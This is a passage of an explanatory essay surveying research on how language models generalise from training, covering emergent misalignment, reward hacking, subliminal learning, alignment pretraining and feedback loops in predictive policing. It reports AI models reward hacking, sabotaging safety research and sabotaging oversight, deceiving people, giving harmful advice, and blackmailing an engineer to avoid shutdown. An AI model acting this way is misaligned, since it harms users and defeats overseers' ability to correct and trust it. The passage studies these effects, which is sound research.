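One such answer could have many causes, so Shaib and colleagues built a training set in which they controlled the grammar. It has 21,606 examples based on facts from Wikipedia, each linking two names by a relation, such as a place and its country or a person and their occupation. Each relation had its own template. The one for countries produced sentences like "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". They kept the wording vague because a phrase like "is located in" would have revealed that the sentence was about geography.

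They then fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of openly available language models, in versions with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters (1B, 7B and 13B). The *in-domain* test presented each pair of names with its own relation's template, and the *cross-domain* test presented the same pairs with another relation's template. The table gives the share of correct completions, in-domain first and cross-domain second, for the versions already trained to follow instructions.

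| Prompt | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

Changing the template roughly halved the scores on exact prompts, even though the names and facts stayed the same. The largest model lost as much as the smallest, as one would expect if the training data rewards the shortcut at every size. Larger models did better on paraphrases within a domain, but size helped much less across domains. Versions of the models without instruction training showed the same pattern.

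Using antonyms to reverse the meaning of a sentence made almost no difference to the models' scores, which Shaib and colleagues take as evidence that syntax can override semantics. But some of the antonym prompts do not fully reverse the meaning. One describes a place as perceived "to lack a superficial detachment with" its country, which, if anything, implies that the two are connected. "France" would therefore be a reasonable answer when the place is Paris.

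The disfluent scores are evidence against the strongest reading of the experiment. Grammar mattered a great deal, but the models also needed words that made some sort of sense. Zewe reported in the MIT News article *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable* that models often gave the correct answer even when the question was complete nonsense. In this experiment they did so at most 28 per cent of the time, even counting the versions without instruction training. By Shaib and colleagues' own criteria, a model that relies on templates should do well in-domain on both antonym and disfluent prompts, and these models did well only on the antonym prompts.

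The vague wording also complicates the cross-domain result. One test prompt used the template for countries to state that the United Kingdom has "a fundamental association with" something. The expected answer was "London", so the model's answer, "England", counted as wrong. Similarly, a template used in training for kinds of thing led a model to complete a sentence about Catalonia with "province" instead of "Spain". These answers show that the model had learned to infer the relation from the template. But apart from the names, little else in the training sentences indicated the relation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models can learn such a link and depend on it, but weaker evidence that they would prefer grammar to meaning when the words make the question clear.

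### GPT-4o and Llama-4-Maverick

Outsiders usually don't know which templates went with which subjects when a finished model was trained. Shaib and colleagues used templates from FlanV2, a collection that turns existing datasets into instructions by inserting each example into fixed wordings. They tried every example with every template and used the model's answers to sort the templates. If a model answered an example correctly with templates 1, 2 and 4 but not with 3 and 5, they treated the first three as in-domain and the other two as cross-domain. They then changed the wording of each template and compared the scores again.

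The table shows two of the tasks. Sentiment140 involves classifying a short social media post as positive, negative or neutral, and E-SNLI is a version of SNLI with explanations. Only OLMo-2 is known to have been trained on both.

| Model and task | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, Sentiment140 | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.33 | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.59 → 0.24 |
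| OLMo-2-7B, E-SNLI | 0.61 → 0.46 | 0.35 → 0.29 | 0.33 → 0.31 | 0.48 → 0.43 |
| GPT-4o, Sentiment140 | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.50 → 0.14 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 0.57 |
| GPT-4o, E-SNLI | 0.44 → 0.21 | 0.89 → 0.72 | 0.89 → 0.74 | 0.33 → 0.21 |
| Llama-4-Maverick, Sentiment140 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.67 → 0.22 | 0.83 → 0.56 | 0.50 → 0.67 |
| Llama-4-Maverick, E-SNLI | 0.84 → 0.81 | 0.53 → 0.53 | 0.60 → 0.56 | 0.72 → 0.73 |

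OpenAI's GPT-4o did worse across domains in nearly every comparison, and its score for summarising news articles with synonym prompts also fell, from 0.81 to 0.38. Shaib and colleagues conclude that even large, fully trained models rely on links between grammar and subject. They also found that this weakness made some models refuse harmful requests less reliably.

However, the sorting method would produce a gap even if grammar had nothing to do with the subject. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the templates are clear and half are confusing, and that a model answers 90 per cent of prompts correctly with clear templates and 40 per cent with confusing ones, whatever the subject. Clear templates will then account for 69 per cent of its right answers but only 14 per cent of its wrong ones. If the synonym versions are as clear or confusing as the originals, the model will score about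 75 per cent on the prompts sorted as in-domain and 47 per cent on the rest. GPT-4o's fall from 0.69 to 0.36 is only slightly larger.

The samples also seem to have been small. All four of the in-domain scores for Meta's Llama-4-Maverick on Sentiment140 are multiples of one sixth, and its cross-domain scores are multiples of one ninth, so a few different answers might have changed them considerably. Some of GPT-4o's results are also hard to explain by templates. On E-SNLI it did twice as well in-domain with random words as with synonyms, though both versions kept the same grammar. Shaib and colleagues call their findings on GPT-4o and Llama-4-Maverick speculative because they could not confirm that either model had been trained on FlanV2.

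### Memorised facts and sensible guesses

Memorised facts alone do not explain how the fine-tuned OLMo-2 models answered. A model that answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" only because it has memorised that Paris goes with France should give the same answer whatever the template, and should score high both in-domain and across domains. The OLMo-2 models failed on about half of the same pairs when the template changed. Memorised facts could still account for many of the answers they got right.

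Shaib and colleagues think memorisation explains Llama-4-Maverick's results on E-SNLI, which barely changed across domains. But the model did better on prompts that kept their meaning (0.84 and 0.72 in-domain) than on those that lost it (0.53 and 0.60), as a model that understood the task would. The scores partly fit both memorisation and understanding.

Answering a garbled question can also be reasonable. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, replaced most of the meaningful words in ordinary texts with invented ones, keeping the word order and endings such as "-ing". They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a sports report published that day, in which a player "dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs". The model recovered "had 88 receptions for 884 yards", though it got the team names wrong. The paper gives selected examples and no success rate,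 but they show that a sentence's form can carry a lot of information about its meaning. A model that uses form to interpret a damaged sentence has not necessarily learned anything wrong, but it makes a mistake if it follows the form when intact words indicate a different meaning.

In one of Shaib and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, was asked what was "not the attitude" of a cheerful post about art and a computer game, and it replied that the attitude was positive. The model seems to have answered from the form of the question, though it may instead have treated the "not" as a mistake.

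A model that answers a question may still have registered a problem with it. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) examined the numbers computed inside 11 models as they processed answerable and unanswerable questions, before they produced any text. A single measurement on those numbers separated the two kinds of question with an average AUC of 0.939. This does not show that the models used the information when they answered.

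### Tests on models of 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated Shaib and colleagues' test on models released in 2026. The closest substitute is *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), which took 30 well-known riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

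Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9 per cent on the real riddles and 50.7 per cent on the altered ones. The 100 people who took the same test did better on the altered riddles, scoring 80.5 per cent against 50.5 per cent on the real ones. In about nine in ten of their mistakes on the altered riddles, the models answered as if there were a trick. All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell the least, and it usually gave the plain answer.

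The altered riddles avoid a weakness of the nonsense prompts, because they are meaningful and most have an obvious answer. Given the first 40 per cent of a riddle, the models could continue up to 43 per cent of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to get the altered version right. The form of the question seems to have prompted the model to recall an answer that no longer applied. But a riddle's form includes its vocabulary and its closing "How is that possible?", so the experiment cannot show that grammar alone was responsible.

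Arena, a website that compares language models, published a test of whether models object to nonsense. Its 100 questions use real technical terms and sound plausible, but make no sense. GPT-4o clearly objected to 12 per cent of them, GPT-5.4 to 48 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 91 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three models that graded the answers, which may have raised its score, but the differences are large. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did best on the altered riddles, objected to only 37 per cent, so a model that handles one kind of misleading form well may still accept another.

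Newer models can also reason at length before answering, and might therefore notice that a question only looks familiar. Shaib and colleagues did not test such models, and Fascendini and colleagues ran theirs without extended reasoning. In Arena's test, more reasoning did not reliably help, and it made performance worse in several model families. Arena suggests this happens because reasoning training rewards models for solving whatever problem they receive, so they use the extra effort to construct an answer.

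## Lessons that spread beyond the training that taught them

Arena's explanation for its nonsense results is only a suggestion, but OpenAI has documented a clear case in which a habit ChatGPT learned in training for one optional style spread to the rest.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign to November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175 per cent more often than before the release and "gremlin" 52 per cent more often, which did not seem alarming at the time.

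The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the one called "Nerdy" had its own *system prompt*, standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation. The prompt instructed the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy responses made up 2.5 per cent of all responses but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as any other response.

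The prompt asks for playfulness but doesn't mention goblins. OpenAI found the rest of the explanation in *reinforcement learning*, or training by a reward signal. It compared outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with those words, so creature metaphors had become an easy way to score highly for playfulness.

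A third of the goblins, however, came from responses without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI tracked both kinds of response during training and found that as mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. A simple model of the training would produce this result. Suppose the reward adds the same amount, δ, to the log-odds of "goblin" whatever the prompt. For a rare word, the odds and the probability are almost equal, so in both cases

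new rate ≈ old rate × e^δ

If δ is 2.3, for instance, goblins rise from 20 to 200 per 100,000 responses with the prompt, and from 1 to 10 without it. The model would have had to learn an exception to keep the habit within Nerdy responses, but the reward scored only those responses, so it didn't train the model to make one.

The habit could also spread through later training, because developers often reuse a model's outputs as training examples. This can create a feedback loop. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI's account does not isolate this effect, so we don't know how much the reused examples added.

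OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after the first check. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data. But OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. Employees noticed this as soon as they tested the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI then added an instruction to Codex not to mention goblins or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction.

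### Insecure code and broadly harmful answers

The reward had favoured the habit that spread through ChatGPT. In *emergent misalignment*, by contrast, fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also produces other kinds that were not in the data. Betley and colleagues discovered this by accident in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The users had not asked for the flaws, and the answers did not mention them. The model then also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Those listed in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) include praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice.

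Betley and colleagues also trained models on two other versions of the data. One had secure code, and the other had the same insecure code but written for users who gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a security class. Neither version produced broad misalignment in their tests, so insecure code alone could not be the cause. They reasoned that a stated purpose accounts for the code without any bad intention, while malice is the natural explanation in the original data.

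Later work found that the second control could also produce misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the insecure code with a stated purpose and asked it the usual test questions, such as how to make a quick buck. It gave almost no misaligned answers. When they added a note about preparing materials for a class to the same questions, 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the note. GPT-4o, trained on the same data as GPT-4.1, reached only 0.3 per cent with the note, so the effect depends on the model.

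Models can also learn broad misbehavior from data other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each set of wrong advice made the model broadly misaligned, and the matching correct advice did not. A model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to get money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonishly wrong advice.

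Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding wrong answers. Because a reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example, they infer that broad misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already contains some representation of it.

In practice, harmful examples would usually be a small part of a much larger collection. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20 per cent of the mixture, fewer than 0.4 per cent of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but this rose to 22.3 per cent when a system prompt told it to write its answer as a Python string. Even with 90 per cent insecure code, the model looked safe on ordinary questions without that prompt.

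In another experiment, researchers trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When one recipe in five was poisoned, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, and never to someone bored on a road trip. The harmful behaviour spread well beyond recipes but remained linked to fish, so a safety test without prompts about fish or the sea would have missed it.

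### When learning to cheat spreads

Researchers wrote the bad behaviour into those datasets on purpose. It can also arise in training meant to teach something useful, through *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing the task. For example, a model that is supposed to write a working program may make the program exit before the tests can run.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned such tricks also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) recounts that standard safety training then made the models behave well in chat-like exchanges, but that they stayed misaligned when working as agents.

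Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the spread from cheating to broader misalignment in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, along with hints about how to cheat. Their safety tests included chances to use blackmail and to frame a colleague. Misalignment rose in the training runs where the model learned to cheat, but not in those where it never did.

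Other groups have found less misalignment from reward hacking than Anthropic did. Wang and colleagues saw more deception and more sabotage of oversight after reward hacking on real coding tasks, but no broad misalignment. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, reproduced part of Anthropic's result in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Yudelson and Ivanov trained two large open models on a varied set of coding tasks in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. The models went on to cheat in structurally different tasks but did not become egregiously misaligned. Models that learn to cheat on some tasks seem to cheat readily on others, but whether they go on to behavior such as blackmail is much less predictable.

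### Traits that pass through numbers

Someone reading the training data could have noticed the insecure code, and perhaps the goblins, but would see nothing wrong in the data that causes *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which researchers tell one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loves cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and separators. They fine-tune a second copy, the student, on the remaining answers without telling it that it loves cats, then ask for its favourite animal. The student names cats more often than it did before. In the paper's own experiments with wolves, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent at the best setting with the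 model's usual system prompt.

Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between different base models (a base model is the one from which a teacher or student starts). They explained this with a mathematical argument, which is easiest to follow in simplified form. Suppose teacher and student start with the same parameters, and let Δ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be a matrix showing how much each output on the number task responds to a small change in each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If training reduces the squared difference, its first step changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive number. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

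Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

which cannot be negative. Copying the teacher's numbers therefore moves the student partly in the direction that gave the teacher its trait, unless the trait had no effect on the numbers at all. The argument does not guarantee that the student moves far enough for anyone to notice. It also fails for a student with different starting parameters, in which the same change Δ would do something else.

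Newer experiments have weakened the condition. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, passed preferences for animals between small models that differed in known ways. They counted the students that named the teacher's animal with a higher probability than any student in a control group, whose teachers had no such preference. The table shows their results for the Pythia models, with OLMo in the last row.

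| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

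Every row has far more successes than chance would produce, so a shared base model is not necessary. But most effects between different models are small, and the strongest ones in Pythia often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) found that a skill could pass between models that share a base, but still found no transfer between unrelated models. The first teacher had learned to count letters with 97.6 per cent accuracy. A student with the same base model, trained only on that teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, improved at counting letters by 16.8 percentage points. In a repeat with a new teacher and student, training changed only the attention weights of each network, and the student improved by 32.5 points, to 59.8 per cent. A student from another model family scored 9.5 per cent, compared with 9.3 per cent for its control.

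Researchers disagree about how the numbers carry the trait. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched the originals only in how often each number came first in a list. In Pythia models, this preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the effect, so much of the signal lay in a slight preference for some numbers over others. In OLMo models, it preserved only 5 to 36 per cent. In earlier studies of larger models, shuffling the teacher's numbers removed most of the effect, which suggests that their order mattered there.

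The effect can also be fragile. In the wolf experiment, removing the system prompt before asking about animals reduced the share from 50.4 to 12.9 per cent. Nief and colleagues attribute subliminal learning to LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to a model instead of the whole model, because the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters, but Tang and colleagues found it after full training. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, left subliminal learning out of their study because they could not produce it reliably. It is a poor way to pass on a trait deliberately, but it shows that removing every mention of a trait from the data may not stop a model from learning it.

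### Stories about misbehaving AI

Before fine-tuning, a language model learns to predict a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. This stage is called *pretraining*, and the text includes novels, news and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down. Someone then tells the model that it is an AI assistant. If it predicts what an AI would do next from what AIs do in its training text, those descriptions could make it more likely to deceive people or resist shutdown itself.

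*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed mainly in their training text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. In these documents, AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other. Each test question described a situation and offered a good and a bad action. The invented documents covered situations from the "article" questions but not from the "textbook" questions. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action, before any further training.

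| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, which did not change the results on the textbook questions. Part of the fall to 9 per cent could come from the model learning the answers to particular situations, since each article question had thousands of matching documents. The fall to 6 per cent on the other questions is better evidence of a general change. The filter flagged more than 9 per cent of the pretraining data and removed neutral discussion of AI as well as stories about evil machines, so the improvement does not show that the stories caused the problem.

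Tice and colleagues then trained all four models as assistants in the same way. With a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model with ordinary pretraining chose the bad action 34 per cent of the time, and the one with good examples 9 per cent. The model pretrained on extra stories of bad behaviour ended up behaving better than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has already learned to represent it clearly.

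In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI tested the same documents on a model similar to its o4-mini, adding them between pretraining and a long course of training in reasoning. On questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In realistic conversations, the model trained on documents about good AI behaviour and the one trained on documents about bad AI behaviour mostly did equally well, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither. All three performed about the same when working as agents. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making the subject of alignment more prominent, regardless of how the AI in them behaved.

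Anthropic gives pretraining text a larger role. In one of its fictional test scenarios, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96 per cent of the time. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that the company's researchers blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* considers two explanations for misbehaviour such as blackmail. Either later training accidentally rewarded it, or it came from pretraining and later training failed to remove it. When Anthropic ran a smaller version of its safety training on a smaller model, the misbehaviour decreased only slightly, which favours the second explanation. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and on stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from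 65 to 19 per cent.

This is good evidence that text about AI can change how a model acts, even in situations unlike those in the text. It is weaker evidence about where the blackmail came from. Good stories might suppress a tendency that the model had learned from human blackmailers, or from thrillers with no AI in them. To show that stories about AI in particular caused it, researchers would have to remove them from the pretraining data of a model capable enough to attempt blackmail.

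Good behaviour can spread too. Anthropic fine-tuned a model on thoughtful advice to users facing ethical dilemmas, and the model behaved better when it faced a dilemma of its own. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios also improved behaviour outside the areas covered in training.

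### Competing explanations

The insecure-code data fits at least two rules: write unsafe code when asked for code, and do harm in general. Every example is about code, so nothing in the data contradicts the second rule. This is another case of underspecification. Some researchers think training settles on the broad rule because it is easier to learn, much as Shah and colleagues' networks relied on the digits and ignored the photographs. If so, adding examples of good behaviour outside coding should rule out the broad rule. Dubiński and colleagues' mixtures of such data did rule it out, but the models learned to do harm when a prompt looked like code, which is still much broader than writing unsafe code.

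A second explanation is that a model learns many *personas* in pretraining, and that fine-tuning changes which one it adopts. To treat this as a problem in probability, suppose, with invented figures, that a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the assistant is helpful rather than malicious. A malicious assistant would insert a security flaw half the time, and a helpful one 1 time in 100. Each insecure answer then multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so after two answers the probability of malice is 96 per cent. If the user has asked for insecure code, both personas would supply it, and the odds stay the same. This explains the result of Betley and colleagues' control, and it predicts that the new persona will appear on any subject.

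The models' internal activity supports part of this account. Wang and colleagues looked for patterns in it that became stronger after fine-tuning on bad advice. One pattern was most active on text associated with a toxic character. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced them. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) searched a million web documents for text linked to such patterns in other models and found recurring stories about domination and about villains in general, not only evil machines.

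Jose and Stastny tested whether changing the association between cheating and villainy, which models may learn in pretraining, would change what else they learn from cheating. They trained Llama on some 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged, but this was a poor guide to what it would learn from cheating. When it later learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never read the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 against 0.25 to 0.36. A prompt during training that called cheating acceptable did prevent the misalignment from spreading. Other documents created a new association between cheating and judging actions by their consequences. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can add an association more easily than they can override an old one.

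*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that similarity to the training data explains more of the spread of harmful behavior than a change in the model's character does. Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how far the model's internal representation of each of 822 test prompts was from the average for the harmful training data. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average tended to get more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Putting the same training content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, reduced misalignment by about half on average.

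Similarity to the training data explains the fishing trip and the Python string well, while the idea that the model adopts a single evil character does not. But similarity explains less than the correlation suggests. Li and colleagues averaged their results over groups of up to 20 prompts, and in three of their four datasets the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which may itself allow more harmful answers. Distance also failed to predict the effect of slightly rewording a prompt. Most importantly, it predicts where harmful answers will appear but doesn't explain why training on insecure code should lead to praise for Nazis instead of, say, careless spelling. Explaining that still seems to require some association between different kinds of harm. The two accounts are compatible if fine-tuning makes the model more likely to act like a villain mainly in situations that resemble the training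 data.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that narrow fine-tuning causes broad misalignment simply by wearing away a model's safety training. If so, fine-tuning should have little effect on a model that never had safety training. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version, so the loss of safety training may contribute but cannot be the whole explanation.

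In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait, such as a favourite animal, from lists of numbers written by a teacher model. The accounts above may not explain this, because the numbers suggest no character and don't resemble questions about animals. A more likely cause is that the same parameters serve many purposes, so a change that alters the numbers a model writes also alters its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traced the trait to a single direction in the teacher's internal activity. When the researchers removed that direction while the teacher was writing its numbers, students learned almost nothing of the trait.

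Mentions of goblins could have spread by either route. If training had made ChatGPT more like its Nerdy character in general, other Nerdy traits, such as enthusiasm for the philosophy of science, should also have increased without the prompt. If training had only made certain words more likely, mentions of goblins would have increased without those other traits. OpenAI published counts only for mentions of the creatures, which fit both explanations.

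## Systems that learn from data they help to create

ChatGPT's goblins may have spread partly through a *feedback loop*, in which a system's outputs change the data it later learns from. A feedback loop can correct or strengthen a wrong lesson, depending on what the new data records about the system's mistakes.

Gwern's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* makes the optimistic case that such errors tend to be self-limiting, because each mistake becomes a counterexample in the next round of training.

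The blurred stars and moons show how quickly this could work. Suppose that in a collection of 10,000 pictures shape gives the right answer 85 per cent of the time and position 95 per cent, but that in use position is unrelated to the answer. Somebody then labels pictures from use and adds them to the collection. After about 2,900 additions, position matches the label in less than 85 per cent of the collection, and shape becomes the better guide. If they add only the pictures that the system got wrong, about 1,200 are enough, because position was misleading in all of them.

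New data corrects a system's mistakes only if somebody notices them, labels them correctly and returns them to the training data, and often nobody can. A bank that turns down an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid the loan, and an employer sees how well applicants work only if it hires them. The bank does learn which of its loans went bad, so its new data corrects the mistake of lending to people who don't repay, but it contains nothing about rejected applicants who would have repaid.

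### Patrols that find crime where they look

Predictive policing software uses records of past crimes to forecast where crime will happen, and police forces use the forecasts to decide where to patrol. Some records come from residents' reports, and others come from officers on patrol, who can only find crimes where they go. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) modelled what happens when the software learns from crimes found on patrols that its own forecasts guided.

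Their simplest model has one officer, two districts and an urn. The urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in district A and a black ball for each one in district B. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. At this stage the model leaves out crimes reported by residents. It also assumes that the officer finds crime at each district's true rate, which is a generous assumption about the police.

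If the officer finds a crime on 10 per cent of visits to either district, the patrols should be split evenly, but the urn does not correct an uneven split. If 70 per cent of the balls are red, the officer spends 70 per cent of days in A, and on average 70 per cent of the new balls are red. Ensign and colleagues show that A's share of the patrols settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the numbers of red and black balls at the start. With one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely, so there is a one in ten chance that A's share ends up between 45 and 55 per cent. If the old records put 30 red balls and 10 black ones in the urn, A's final share averages 75 per cent, so years of new data do not, on average, remove the original imbalance.

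Now suppose that the officer finds a crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B. If the urn contains n_A red balls and n_B black ones, the probability that the next recorded crime is in A is

0.10 n_A / (0.10 n_A + 0.11 n_B)

A has 48 per cent of the crime (10/21), so it should get 48 per cent of the patrols. If the urn starts with equal numbers of balls, the next recorded crime has a 48 per cent chance of being in A. But A's share of the balls then gradually falls, so the officer goes there less often and finds even fewer of its crimes. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run all the patrols go to B.

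With such similar rates, however, the long-run outcome takes an extremely long time to arrive. On average, the number of black balls grows in proportion to the number of red ones raised to the power of 1.1. If both start at ten, there will be about 1,600 black balls by the time there are 1,000 red ones, and A will still get 39 per cent of the patrols. Its share would not fall to 10 per cent until the officer had recorded tens of billions of crimes there. Over any period that matters to a city, the starting records and luck would affect the patrols at least as much as the small difference in crime.

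The process is much faster when the districts differ more and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California. They started with one ball for each past incident, 609 in the first district and 379 in the second, and used survey-based estimates of drug use as the true crime rates. Each day, every ball had a 1 per cent chance of disappearing. The first district should have received 56.7 per cent of the patrols, but its share rose towards 100 per cent over 1,000 simulated days.

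Residents' reports weaken the loop, because people report crimes whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports cannot remove the error entirely, but their formula implies that reports can make it very small. With crime rates of 10 and 11 per cent, and equal weight for reports and patrol records, A gets 46.4 per cent of the patrols instead of 47.6. If reports have a tenth of the weight, its share falls to 38 per cent. These figures depend on residents reporting crime at the true rate in both districts, and Ensign and colleagues cite evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

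Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. If 90 per cent of patrols go to district A and 10 per cent to district B, the software should discard 90 per cent of the crimes that officers find in A and 10 per cent of those they find in B. The remaining records are then proportional to the districts' crime rates, and in simulations the patrols moved towards the right split. The correction requires knowing how often police patrolled each district, which a list of crimes does not show. It also worked in simulations of PredPol, a program used by Los Angeles and other American cities, though the forecasts remained noisy. The researchers did not measure how much any real police force had been affected.

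### Stable models and good models

Perdomo and colleagues proposed a general theory of such loops in 2020. They use the term *performative prediction* for prediction that influences the outcome it is about. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two everyday examples. If a website predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A forecast of light traffic on a road has the opposite effect, because drivers switch to that road and fill it.

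The usual theory of machine learning assumes a fixed distribution of data. Here the distribution depends on the model, so let D(θ) be the distribution that results from using a model with parameters θ. Risk(θ, D) is again the model's average penalty on data from D. A model θ_S is *performatively stable* if no other model does better on the data that θ_S produces:

Risk(θ_S, D(θ_S)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ_S)) for every θ

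A model θ_O is *performatively optimal* if no other model would do better on the data that the other model would itself produce:

Risk(θ_O, D(θ_O)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ)) for every θ

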